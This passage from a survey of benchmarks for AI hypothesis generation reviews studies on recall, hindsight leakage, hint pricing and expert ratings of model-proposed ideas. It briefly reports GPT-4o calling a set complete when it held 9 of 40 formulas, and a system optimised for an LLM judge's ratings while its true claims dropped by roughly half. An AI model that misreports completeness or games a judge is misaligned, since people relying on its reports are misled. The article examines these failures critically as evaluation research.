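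This formula describes the tendency better than the experiment, because it assumes independent draws, while the task gives the model a history of its earlier proposals. With as many independent draws as there are hypotheses, even a model equally likely to propose each hypothesis would recover only about 63% of a large set. GPT-5 could do better because it had the history. The history also makes its repeats a clearer failure, since a model that never repeated a valid proposal would have recovered all 160 networks.

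The missing hypotheses were mostly complicated ones. On the full formula problems, GPT-5 recovered 68% of the admissible formulas with up to three logical operators (such as "and", "or" and "not"), but none of the seven models recovered any with four or five. Tripling the number of proposals raised recovery by 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4 but lowered it by 1.4 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking for a formula with an exact number of operators worked better for some models. It raised Grok-4's recovery of complicated formulas from zero to 17.2%, but DeepSeek-R1's overall recovery fell from 25.6% to 6.4%. Where it helped, a person had done part of the search by specifying how many operators to use.

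Model outputs were unreliable in indicating whether all the right answers had been found. On one problem with 40 admissible formulas, GPT-4o found nine, and its output described the set as complete.

The model never sees the program's list of admissible hypotheses, so it has to come up with them itself. However, every hypothesis must be a network, so the model can propose an unusual one but has no way to suggest that the problem isn't about networks.

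### Scoring the drafts and the choice

When every claim can be checked, an experimenter can also score the drafts that a system discards. Yang and Shi did this in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), using two databases of machine-learning results. One, NAS-Bench-201, records how well every network in a family of small neural networks performed. A model had to propose claims such as "replacing one component helps more when another is absent." Of the 1,740 possible claims of this form, 198 are true, so a random claim is right 11% of the time.

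Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right 79% of the time when it simply wrote ten claims, and 83% of the time when it drafted 30 and then chose ten in a separate step. But a system can reach a high percentage by making obvious claims. Yang and Shi therefore also compared the claims with the expectations of a panel of other language models:

R = Σ (T − π)

T is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. π is the panel's probability that the claim is true, adjusted to match how often claims with similar ratings are true. A claim with a π of 0.3 adds 0.7 to the score if it is true and subtracts 0.3 if it is false.

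Ten claims written directly scored 1.10 on average. Ten claims drawn at random from the pools of 30 scored 1.32, and the ten that the model itself chose from those pools scored 2.87. Drafting more claims added about 0.2, and choosing among them added about 1.5. The model was told to choose claims that it believed but expected other models to doubt. The gain disappeared when it was told to choose the most likely claims instead.

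This evidence isolates selection unusually well because the random draws came from the same pools as the chosen claims, but it is narrow. The 240 claims chosen over 24 runs included only 93 different ones, and leaving out the ten most influential removed the gain over the original direct runs. Yang and Shi tested the full procedure with only one model on one database.

They also used an automatic optimiser to redesign the system's prompts and steps so that an LLM judge would rate its claims higher for novelty and quality. The ratings rose, but the share of true claims fell by between 46% and 68%, depending on the model and the database. Without the databases, the higher ratings would have looked like progress. The optimised instructions banned two types of claim as obvious to experts, and those were the types most often true. Only one optimised system was tested, so optimising for a judge's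 ratings may not always reduce the share of true claims this much.

### Mechanisms hidden in real datasets

Scientists usually state explanations in ordinary language, which allows more explanations than anyone can list. MechHypoBench, the benchmark from *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, accepts explanations in ordinary language and still has a known answer for each task.

Its developers began with mechanisms from published papers in 14 scientific fields. They turned each mechanism into a graph of processes, with equations and numbers that determine how the processes behave, and paired it with a real dataset that other scientists had collected for another purpose. The dataset's columns fill up to four roles: the factor under study (the driver), its surroundings (the context), earlier exposure (the history) and the stage of the process (the phase). In the paper's chemistry example,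 these are the concentration of a reactant, the surface state of a catalyst, the catalyst's pretreatment and the stage of the reaction.

For each set of conditions in the dataset, the developers use the mechanism to calculate a response, such as how selectively the reaction makes one product, and then add noise. The responses are artificial, but the conditions keep the gaps and groupings of real measurements. The developers also replace terms specific to the source so that an agent can't recognise the paper and recall its explanation, though the labels still show each variable's role.

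The agent analyses part of the data and writes a hypothesis. The benchmark then tests the hypothesis's predictions under conditions the agent has not seen. Each test compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as a higher and a lower concentration with the same catalyst, pretreatment and stage, and checks whether the hypothesis correctly predicts that the response goes up, goes down or stays the same.

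A separate language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, works out the predictions. It receives only the hypothesis and a description of the comparison, and it assigns a probability to each of the three directions. The developers did not let the agent answer for itself, because it might use something it had noticed in the data but never put into its hypothesis. The main score, Mechanism Consequence Agreement (MCA), is the share of comparisons in which the direction that the interpreter considers likeliest is the true one:

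MCA = comparisons with the right likeliest direction / all comparisons

The developers also gave the interpreter the true mechanism, a mismatched one and no hypothesis at all, which shows what a score means:

| What the interpreter received | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with equations and numbers | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism in words (qualitative reference) | 87.6% | 82.9% |
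| Hypotheses from GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| Hypotheses from AI-Scientist-v2 | 59.2% | 43.8% |
| Mismatched mechanism (shuffled control) | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No hypothesis (empty control) | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The shuffled control is a better baseline than the empty one. Without a hypothesis, the interpreter probably tends to predict no change, which is usually wrong, while any definite mechanism leads it to get some directions right by luck. GPT-5.6 Sol covered a little over half the distance from the shuffled control to the qualitative reference on easy tasks and about a fifth on hard ones.

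The developers called a task hard if a simple model that considered each factor separately got at least six of ten comparisons wrong, and easy if it got one to three wrong. An agent that only reports overall trends will therefore often predict the wrong direction on hard tasks. This may be why Claude Sonnet 5 scored 28.8% on them, lower than a mechanism taken from a different task.

Unfinished work also lowered the scores. The general-purpose agents had 30 minutes per task, and between 11 and 86 of the 300 tasks ended without a valid output, depending on the set-up. The developers scored these tasks at about 17%, as if the agent had offered no hypothesis. An agent that scored 50% on the tasks it finished but left a fifth of all tasks unfinished would score about 43% overall. The results therefore reflect how well agents finish on time as well as how well they propose a mechanism.

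The idea-producing component of AI-Scientist-v2, an agent designed to do research and write whole papers, scored about five points lower than Codex, although both ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving Codex written instructions for scientific analysis raised its scores by at most 1.5 points.

Summaries of the evidence helped much more. On 40 tasks, the developers gave agents a precomputed account of how the response varied across the conditions in the data. The summaries contained no new observations but raised MCA by 10.0 points for both GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the agents had to keep structured notes of their own findings instead, MCA rose by only about two points.

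Agents therefore fail partly before they form any hypothesis, when they have to notice which patterns need explaining. Keeping notes can't make up for a pattern that the agent never found. The summaries may also have saved time, but even on tasks that agents completed in every condition, the interpreter gave the true directions a higher probability when the agents had read the summaries. Agents with summaries still scored below a written statement of the true mechanism, so they also had trouble turning known patterns into an explanation.

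Scoring a hypothesis by its predictions avoids penalising unfamiliar wording, but it can't always distinguish between two mechanisms. For example, a reaction may slow down because molecules are blocking the catalyst or because the catalyst is breaking down. Both hypotheses predict the slowdown, so showing which is right would require a comparison on which their predictions differ. MCA also ignores the size of a change, so a hypothesis can get a perfect score even if every magnitude it predicts is wrong.

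### Equations that a model cannot simply recall

The right answer in equation discovery is the formula that produced the measurements given to the system. Many benchmarks, however, use famous formulas from physics textbooks, which a language model may recognise from the variable names. *LLM-ACES* (2026), a tool for finding equations that describe changing systems, exactly recovered 31 of 120 equations from a collection based on Richard Feynman's physics lectures and 17 of 63 from another benchmark. Its developers took this as a sign of recall. A good search could also produce exact matches, so they replaced all the meaningful variable names with labels such as x₀ and x₁. This leaves the data unchanged, so a model that had been finding the equations from the numbers should do about as well as before.

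Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-SRBench*, changed the equations instead. For 111 problems, they took a known formula and solved it for a different variable. For example, the kinetic energy formula, E = ½mv², could become a formula for mass, m = 2E/v². For another 128 problems, they combined familiar terms with invented ones. A reaction rate might contain the usual term −kA, where A is a concentration, plus a term such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴) that isn't in the standard model. They checked that each equation could be solved, and two experts checked that it was plausible.

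The best system found the right form in 31.5% of the rearranged problems, and the best result on the problems with invented terms was 28.1%. These figures are weak evidence about current systems, because the models tested were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison with recall remains more useful. Without any data, none of the three models solved more than 7.2% of the rearranged problems, and they solved none of the invented ones in chemistry, biology or materials science. The figure for rearranged problems is low partly because Shojaee and colleagues had removed problems that a language model could solve without data.

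Models can still get some help from memory. *A-SR* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a newer system, warns that a rearranged equation can keep recognisable pieces and that the task description can still give useful hints. A scientist would have such hints too, so removing them all would make the test less like science. But a score obtained with them reflects both what the model inferred from the data and what it already knew about the field.

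### Guessing the designer's rule

A new dataset has no published answer for a model to remember, yet the model may guess the rule because the rule makes sense. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HypoBench*, show how much this matters. Their artificial tasks hide rules in data about, for example, college admissions or shoe sales, often inside ordinary prose, so that a model must first work out which features matter. The score is a product:

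hypothesis discovery rate = share of true features found × accuracy of their described effects

A system that finds four of five features and describes their effects with an average accuracy of 0.5 scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The best model scored 93.8% on the simplest tasks, but the best score was only 38.8% when a rule combined features in three or four steps.

On the simplest admissions and shoe tasks, all four models scored above 50% without seeing any data, because a rule such as "students with an A in maths are admitted" is easy to guess from the topic alone. The researchers then inverted the admissions rules, so that students with an F in maths were admitted. Given the data, most of the models still found the simple inverted rules, but the average score fell below 15% as the rules grew more complex. Inverted rules separate learning from guessing well, because a model that relies on its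 expectations will get them wrong.

In OpenHypBench, from *Searching for What Matters* (2026), the system has more to find. It gets a table with 53 to 65 variables and up to ten million rows, and has to find what affects one named outcome. It isn't told how many mechanisms there are or which variables they involve. Across 15 such tasks, the developers planted 351 mechanisms, such as a threshold above which a variable starts to matter or an effect that exists only in one group of people.

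A program tests each proposal by changing the relevant variable in the hidden model and measuring what happens to the outcome. Precision is the share of proposals that are correct, whether or not anyone planted them. Recall is the share of planted mechanisms that the system found. The developers' own agent reached a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.51, compared with 0.31 and 0.39 for Claude Code. Their agent missed 172 planted mechanisms. For 119 of these (69%), it found a relevant variable but got the form or size of the effect wrong.

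A plain language model that could not run code on the data had a recall of 0.33, not far behind Claude Code. Its precision was only 0.18, so it made many wrong guesses, but the planted mechanisms must often have been guessable. One possible reason is that Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the mechanisms to plant, while all the tested systems with a language model used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two models from the same company may well propose similar mechanisms. Repeating the test with models from other companies, or with inverted mechanisms, would show how much this similarity helped.

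Artificial worlds in general share this weakness. They remove most contamination and make truth checkable, which no test on open scientific questions can do, but their designers decide what kinds of explanation exist. The designers also guarantee that the data can reveal the answer. In MechHypoBench and OpenHypBench, the variables that matter are always somewhere in the table, whereas real records may omit them. If the records of Semmelweis's hospital had not mentioned autopsies, he could not have reached his hypothesis by analyzing them and would have had to think of something that nobody had written down.

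## Tests rebuilt from published papers

Experimenters can use published papers to test hypothesis generation on real science. They hide a paper's central idea, give a model some of what scientists knew before the paper was published, and ask what it would propose. They then grade the proposal against the paper's idea.

Such a test can score a model too low or too high. It can penalise good alternatives, because the paper contains only one of the ideas that someone could sensibly have pursued. If ten ideas were equally promising and a model proposed one of them at random, it would match the paper only 10% of the time. Contamination can make the score too high, because a model that saw the paper in training can match it by recall.

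The materials can also reveal the answer. Whoever writes the question usually knows the answer already and may narrow the search without meaning to. This problem, called hindsight leakage, differs from contamination because the clue is in the task rather than in the model's training data.

### Charging for hints

Most of these tests give the model a fixed amount of help without measuring how much it helps. In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) count every hint against the model. They want to know the probability that a model produces a paper's idea without help, which may be too low to measure by sampling.

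The model being tested, called the generator, produces multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model, the guide, has a summary of the paper and selects an answer. An answer to which the generator assigned probability p counts as a hint of −log₂ p bits. An answer with a probability of one half counts as one bit, and one with a probability of one in 1,000 counts as about ten.

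The paper illustrates this with ResNet, a well-known neural network design. The generator's first question is which field the idea belongs to, with probabilities of 0.45 for language, 0.30 for computer vision and 0.25 for robotics. The guide picks computer vision, which adds 1.74 bits to the total. After two more questions, the generator proposes the right idea, for a total of 7.38 bits.

The total also includes a charge for ideas that the judge accepts only some of the time:

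K = Σ −log₂ p(chosen answer) − log₂(judge's pass rate)

chance of success without hints ≥ average of 2^(−K)

The second line holds because the generator could run without a guide and sample its own answers from the probabilities it assigned. In the ResNet example, it would pick the same three answers about once in 167 runs (2^7.38 ≈ 167). Other answers might lead to the same idea, so the chance of reaching it is at least that high. The generator receives only the guide's choices, so the guide can't pass on information that isn't counted. Going back to retry a step also adds to the total, by about 5.3 bits for a second attempt.

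Wen, Ma and Liang tested five generators on 87 deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. Each paper had ranked first for its day on a list run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An LLM judge applied two standards to the generators' proposals. The looser standard, an equally sensible idea in the same direction, required a proposal to share the paper's research direction and type of contribution, and to be concrete, coherent and about as plausible as the paper's idea. The stricter standard, recovering the paper's own idea, also required the central object of the research and the mechanism that defines it.

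One of their examples is SkillNet, a shared library of skills for AI agents. Claude Fable 5 identified the field after 11.9 bits of hints and reached the idea of a reusable skill library after 32.8. At 48.2 bits it proposed a shared hub with an LLM judge deciding which skills to keep, and this proposal passed the looser standard. At 64.1 bits it added a structure that organises the skills and their relations, and the proposal passed the stricter standard. The proposal never mentioned creating skills from public code repositories, which is part of SkillNet, so a proposal can pass without containing everything in the paper.

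The average costs for Claude Opus 5, on the 74 papers whose ideas it recovered, show which hints it needed:

| What the hints supplied | Bits to reach the same direction | Bits to reach the paper's idea |
|---|---|---|
| Field, from a fixed tree of topics | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Type of contribution | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Answers about details of the idea | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Missing key terms | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| Corrections, submissions, retries and changing standards | 5.2 | 8.9 |
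| Total | 56.8 | 72.2 |

The difference between the totals measures how heavily a single answer key penalizes good alternatives. Recovering the paper's idea took 15.4 more bits than reaching a sensible idea in the same direction, so it was about 40,000 times less likely by this measure.

Missing key terms accounted for most of the bits needed to reach either standard. The generator could list candidate phrases and, if none was right, guess the first two letters of the missing one. For the looser standard, these letter hints made up under a quarter of the key terms chosen but more than half of the bits they required. So the generator often lacked the concept it needed, which a test with a supplied pool would provide. By the same measure, picking the one right answer from a list of 16 takes only four bits, because a blind guess is right one time in 16.

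The median number of bits needed to recover a paper's idea was 69.9 for Claude Fable 5.1, 70.4 for Opus 5, 71.6 for GPT-6 Astra and 102.4 for the open-weight model GLM 5.3. At 69.9 bits, the lower bound on the chance of success without hints is about one in 10²¹. This is the chance of producing one particular idea, and a model may have many other good ones. Similarly, GLM 5.3 needed a median of 1,147 bits to reproduce the summaries word for word, which doesn't mean it can't write a good summary. The study has no human baseline, so it is unclear how many hints a researcher would need to arrive at a colleague's idea.

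Picking at random among Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Astra lowered the median number of bits to 55.8, which raises the lower bound about 18,000-fold compared with Fable 5.1 alone. Combining two runs of Opus 5 on a separate set of 40 papers saved only about two bits. The comparison is rough because the papers differ, but it suggests that these models don't all miss the same ideas and that a second model doesn't mostly repeat the first.

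All these results concern coverage. The guide has the answer and steers the generator towards it, so the generator never has to pick out a good idea from bad ones. Wen, Ma and Liang point out that their benchmark doesn't test whether a model can identify which ideas will work.

### What the question gives away

*ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) also varies how much information a model receives, but in three fixed steps. The model first gets only a paper's topic and research question, then also the null hypothesis (the claim that the experiment will find no effect), and finally the experimental procedure as well. At each step, it predicts the paper's main finding in one sentence.

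GPT-5 splits the prediction and the real finding into separate claims about what affects what, and checks whether they agree. The score, called F1, combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. A claim that contradicts the paper lowers the score, but an irrelevant one costs nothing. These are the average scores over 45 papers found by searching for three types of material:

| Model | Topic and question | With null hypothesis | With procedure too |
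|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Giving the model the null hypothesis raised scores by 0.11 to 0.19, while giving it the procedure changed them by 0.02 at most. A null hypothesis identifies the variables, as in "this treatment makes no difference to the material's strength". The model then mostly has to choose between "increases" and "decreases", which makes the task much closer to selection. It can usually rule out "no change" too, because Lew and colleagues designed their extraction process around findings that reject the null hypothesis.

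The first step can also give away part of the hypothesis. GPT-5 wrote each research question after reading the paper and its hypothesis, with instructions to leave out details that pointed to the answer. In one study, scientists compared a new potash salt treatment for plant fibres in plastic with the usual sodium hydroxide treatment. Given only the topic and question, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both predicted how potash would compare with sodium hydroxide. The topic or question had almost certainly named the treatments, so the models didn't have to think of trying potash, which may have been the hardest part of the original research.

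GPT-5.4's 0.70 at the first step is therefore weak evidence of open-ended generation, and the choice of papers weakens it further. The keyword search returned several literature reviews, which have no experiment to predict, and put a study of when to perform tracheostomies under "mechanical materials". On the papers about bioactive materials, where reviews were common, GPT-5.4 scored 0.84 from the topic and question alone but 0.77 with everything supplied. Some of these findings may have been easy to guess.

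### Matching any later paper

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, reduce the penalty on good alternatives by accepting a match with any later paper. A model gets a research question and up to five earlier papers, and writes a proposal. A program then finds the ten most similar papers from after the cut-off date, and an LLM judge scores how closely the proposal matches each one. The Future Alignment Score (FAS) is the highest of these scores:

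FAS(proposal) = max s(proposal, later paper)

Wang and colleagues take the maximum because a proposal only has to anticipate one real line of work. An average would favour vague proposals that are a little like everything in their area.

Three small models improved after training on 2,823 examples built from 2024 machine-learning papers. The examples showed how to get from gaps in earlier work to a hypothesis, a method and an experiment. On 819 test examples built from 2025 papers, the score of the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, rose from 63.0 to 69.7, a relative gain of 10.6%. The other two models gained about 5%.

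The research question mattered more than the training. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B scored 62.6 with only the question, 51.3 with only the earlier papers and 63.0 with both. Adding the question to the papers raised the score by 11.7 points, while adding the papers to the question raised it by only 0.4. Wang and colleagues derived each question from the hidden paper, using a prompt meant to keep the paper's key ideas out of the question. Some of the 11.7 points may come from fair help, since researchers usually start with a topic too, but the experiment can't separate that help from hindsight leakage. The selection of earlier papers also involved hindsight, because a language model picked them from the hidden paper's references.

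FAS still penalises originality. It favours fashionable proposals, which have many later papers to match, over brilliant ones that nobody took up. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against using the score alone to train systems meant to produce unconventional ideas.

A match with a later paper doesn't show that a proposal works, so a coding agent tested two high-scoring proposals. One was a prompting method with a reported relative accuracy gain of 4.17% on a mathematics test, where it solved 50 of 100 problems and the best alternative solved 48. It needed about 14 model calls per problem, compared with five for that alternative, and did worse on a test of logical reasoning.

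### Removing the conclusion

In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present HypoArena, a benchmark with no answer key. It has 988 cases from biomedical science, machine learning, social science, financial analysis, IT failures and accident investigations. Each case describes what was known before anyone reached a conclusion. The model proposes one hypothesis in the scientific domains and any number in the others.

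GPT-5.4 wrote these descriptions from finished documents. For a scientific paper, it combined the background with earlier literature and left out the hypothesis and findings. For an accident report, it kept the timeline, instrument readings and physical evidence, but removed the official cause, the recommendations and phrases such as "contributed to". A separate auditing agent then compared each description with the source to check that the description didn't reveal the hidden hypothesis, that the hypothesis was faithful to the source, and that the evidence supported it. Failed cases went back for revision until they passed or the budget ran out.

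Experts reviewed 60 cases, and 92% met all four criteria. None of the criteria was directly about whether a description gave away the answer. The closest one required the description to leave room for other plausible hypotheses, and all 60 met it.

Deleting the conclusion doesn't remove all the hindsight, though. An accident report may describe a particular valve in detail because the investigators found that it mattered, so a model reading the report has to pick the valve out of a few dozen facts instead of thousands. Similarly, an edited version of Semmelweis's account of childbed fever could omit every mention of infection and still include the autopsies, which point to the cause.

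An LLM judge compared the hypotheses of 15 models in pairs, judging each pair in both orders, and a statistical method turned the results into ratings. Hypotheses from the original documents were included anonymously as a sixteenth entry. They ranked fourth with a rating of 1,591, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1,654), Claude Opus 4.6 (1,653) and GPT-5.4 (1,631).

GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models being compared, wrote the sixteenth entry by extracting hypotheses from the finished documents, or inferring them where the document stated none. Because experts didn't write that entry, the result doesn't show that three models propose better hypotheses than experts. Some of the documents were also conference papers that reviewers had rejected.

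The ranking also depended on the judging. A second LLM judge put the entry from the documents seventh, while the same entry came first when the first judge scored each entry separately instead of in pairs. Experts also judged 1,500 pairs, and their ranking of the models was close to the first judge's. But the published comparison leaves out the entry from the documents, so it does not show whether people would have preferred the models' hypotheses.

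More importantly, nobody checked which hypotheses were true. The judge assessed qualities such as insight and justification, and a wrong explanation can have both. Even if investigators had established the cause of an accident by examining the wreckage, their explanation could lose to a more elaborate guess. MechHypoBench can score hypotheses by their predictions only because its developers built the mechanisms themselves. LLM judges can also disagree sharply with experts about novelty, according to research that Wen, Ma and Liang cite.

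HypoArena offers some evidence on how systems lose good ideas. Zhong and colleagues also ran each model with a set of structured techniques for analysing evidence. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rating by nearly 60 points, while other models gained. In several of the logs they inspected, a system worked out multiple plausible explanations but lost most of them in selection, leaving them out of its final answer.

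### Where date cut-offs fail

The usual protection against recall is a date cut-off, because a model without search can't remember a paper that appeared after its training data ended. Lew and colleagues used papers from March 2026 and kept the models offline. Wen, Ma and Liang also removed any paper that one of their generators could recall from its title. They found no significant link between a paper's date and the number of bits it required, whereas older papers should have required fewer bits if the models had partly memorised them.

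A cut-off based on journal publication dates can let in papers that a model has already seen, because an article may have been online as a preprint for a year. *Reconstruction* (2026) uses the date on which a paper first became public. In this benchmark, models receive the references of a hidden paper and try to recover its idea. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.8, matched 13.3% of 643 papers. A system in which several models proposed ideas, reviewed one another's and ran a tournament averaged 36.0%. On the 236 papers that first became public after 22 March 2026, the system averaged 31.1%, so recall of older papers probably explains little of its success.

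The gain from 13.3% to 36.0% may reflect a larger pool of ideas, better selection or both. *Reconstruction* leaves to future work a comparison of systems with equal numbers of candidates, which would separate these explanations. A published paper's references also reflect hindsight, because its authors finished choosing them after they had their idea, so the list already narrows millions of papers to a small relevant set.

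Some tests apply date cut-offs unevenly. HypoArena has none for its 146 cases of IT failures, which come from company blogs and widely used public collections. Zhong and colleagues argue that reports this specific are unlikely to appear word for word in training data. But a model could still identify the cause of a failure if its training data described that cause in other words. The accident reports date from 2025 or later, but the accidents may have been in the news long before.

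Every cut-off also works only for a time, because later models may train on the papers in the test. ProjectionBench therefore draws new papers from the previous six months, which keeps the answers out of training data but doesn't remove hindsight from the questions. Experimenters could measure the effect of that hindsight by starting with questions that scientists published before anyone knew the answer, such as the open problems listed in a review article. They could then test how much better models do on the same problems when someone who has read the solution writes the question.

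## Ratings by working scientists

Experts can rate a hypothesis that matches no published paper and has no known answer. They can also recognise a good alternative that would count as wrong under a single answer key. But their ratings are opinions, usually about untested ideas. Shahhosseini and colleagues require a creative idea to be both novel and valuable, and they warn that such judgments remain subjective because the field has no standard way to make them.

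### A blind comparison with researchers

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared a language model's ideas with those of researchers in natural language processing. They recruited 49 researchers to write one idea each and 79 to review ideas; 24 did both. Every idea proposed a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as reducing bias or writing code. The writers had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. They earned $300 each, and the five with the highest-rated ideas earned another $1,000.

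For each human idea, the system supplied one on the same topic. All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It retrieved papers on each topic, wrote 4,000 short ideas, removed duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing proposals in pairs. Reviewers saw the ideas it ranked highest and a third set, which Si had picked by hand from the same pool.

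| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas | AI ideas, model's choice | AI ideas, Si's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead on novelty held up in three separate statistical analyses. The human ideas' small lead on feasibility could easily be due to chance. In their comments, reviewers often called the AI ideas vague about implementation or too demanding; one proposal required retraining a model with 176 billion parameters. They found the human ideas more practical but sometimes only a small step beyond existing work. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85) but barely with feasibility (0.10).

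### Sampling thousands of ideas and choosing a few

Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct by an automatic measure of similarity, even though the prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. New ideas became rarer as sampling went on, so a longer run would have added little.

Reviewers saw 49 of the model's roughly 1,400 distinct ideas across the seven topics, the top 3.5% by its own ranking. By contrast, 37 of the 49 human writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, therefore treats the result as a comparison between two whole processes of generating and selecting ideas. The writers may also have rejected several ideas before writing one down, but the study did not record those.

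Si's hand-picked set gives some evidence about selection alone, because it came from the same pool as the model's choices. The two sets shared 17 ideas and differed in the other 32. Averaged by idea, Si's set scored 0.49 points higher overall, so the 32 ideas Si preferred scored about 0.75 points higher than the 32 they replaced. Si and colleagues tested each AI set only against the human ideas, so some of this gain may be chance. For novelty, the same calculation gives a gain of only about 0.25 points. Both sets scored well above the human ideas for novelty, which suggests that this advantage came mostly from the pool rather than from how either selector chose. To confirm this, reviewers would have had to rate a random sample of the pool.

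It is unclear how much the model's ranking contributed. In an earlier trial on pairs of conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, the model picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. But on the study's own ideas, it agreed with the reviewers only 53.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The reviewers hardly agreed with one another either. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to identify the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% for reviewers of finished conference papers. So the model may have ranked the ideas poorly, or the reviews may have been too noisy to show that it ranked them well. Averages over more than 100 reviews can still reveal a difference between two groups of ideas, but two to four reviews are a weak guide to the quality of any single idea.

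### Carrying the ideas out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ratings predicted results. They randomly assigned ideas from the first study to 43 researchers, giving 19 a human idea and 24 an AI idea. Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and could change details such as datasets but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

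| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the experiments, the AI ideas' scores had fallen significantly further than the human ideas' on all four measures, leaving the human ideas ahead on each. That lead is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the study shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage but not that the human ideas were better. People spent less time carrying out the AI ideas than the human ones, 94 hours against 113. However, reviewers rated the two groups' code equally highly and found it about equally faithful to the original ideas, so poorer work probably doesn't explain the drop in the AI ideas'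 scores.

Disappointing experiments can explain why the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell, but they can't easily explain why their novelty scores fell by a full point. The central methods hadn't changed, and the human ideas kept their novelty scores. Part of the AI ideas' original novelty score probably reflected how the proposals read, and reviewers who could see the finished work were less impressed.

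Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Afterwards, reviewers could check the results and noticed problems such as missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. The researchers had also substituted automatic scoring for planned studies with human judges in six of the AI ideas and none of the human ones. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

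Selection may have contributed too. The system used a language model to pick the most promising-looking ideas from a pool of hundreds, while each person submitted a single idea. If some ideas look better than they are, this selection will favour them, and their scores will fall when someone tries them. Si and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require carrying out a random sample of the pool as well.

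Scores from before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. The original ratings would therefore have been a poor guide to which projects to fund. The 24 AI projects were all about prompting and all came from a 2024 model, so they are limited evidence about other fields or newer systems.

### Hypotheses about the raters' own puzzles

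Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger survey, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, in fields where researchers more often state explicit hypotheses. They collected 121,640 preprints from after 2023, 68% in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. For each preprint, OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the authors' hypotheses and, separately, the scientific puzzle with some background. A filter discarded any puzzle containing a sentence too similar to one of the authors' hypotheses.

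The researchers gave the puzzles to 26 language models. Seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and 19 were ordinary chat models. Each model proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had. The authors then rated each of five AI hypotheses about their own puzzle from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and from 1 to 7 for how likely they were to study it in a new paper.

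Invitations reached 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 (6%) took part. After quality checks, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 participants remained. Participants and nonrespondents were similar in age, productivity, citations and previous work involving AI. They may still have differed in attitude, since people with strong feelings about AI could have been more likely to reply. Participants also knew that a machine had written the hypotheses.

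Bao and colleagues chose the five hypotheses for each paper to be as different from one another as possible, without regard to quality, whereas Si's reviewers saw a system's best ideas. The scientists' ratings are therefore closer to a measure of what the models generate. But the scientists did not rate any human hypotheses, so their ratings can't show whether the models did better or worse than people.

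### Predicting no effect

Bao and colleagues compared models with human authors without using ratings. They counted how often each proposed a null hypothesis, meaning a prediction that an effect or difference is absent, and excluded the routine "no difference" statement that accompanies a statistical test. Authors proposed a null hypothesis in 0.8% of papers. Every model did so less often, nearly all of them in under 0.4% of cases.

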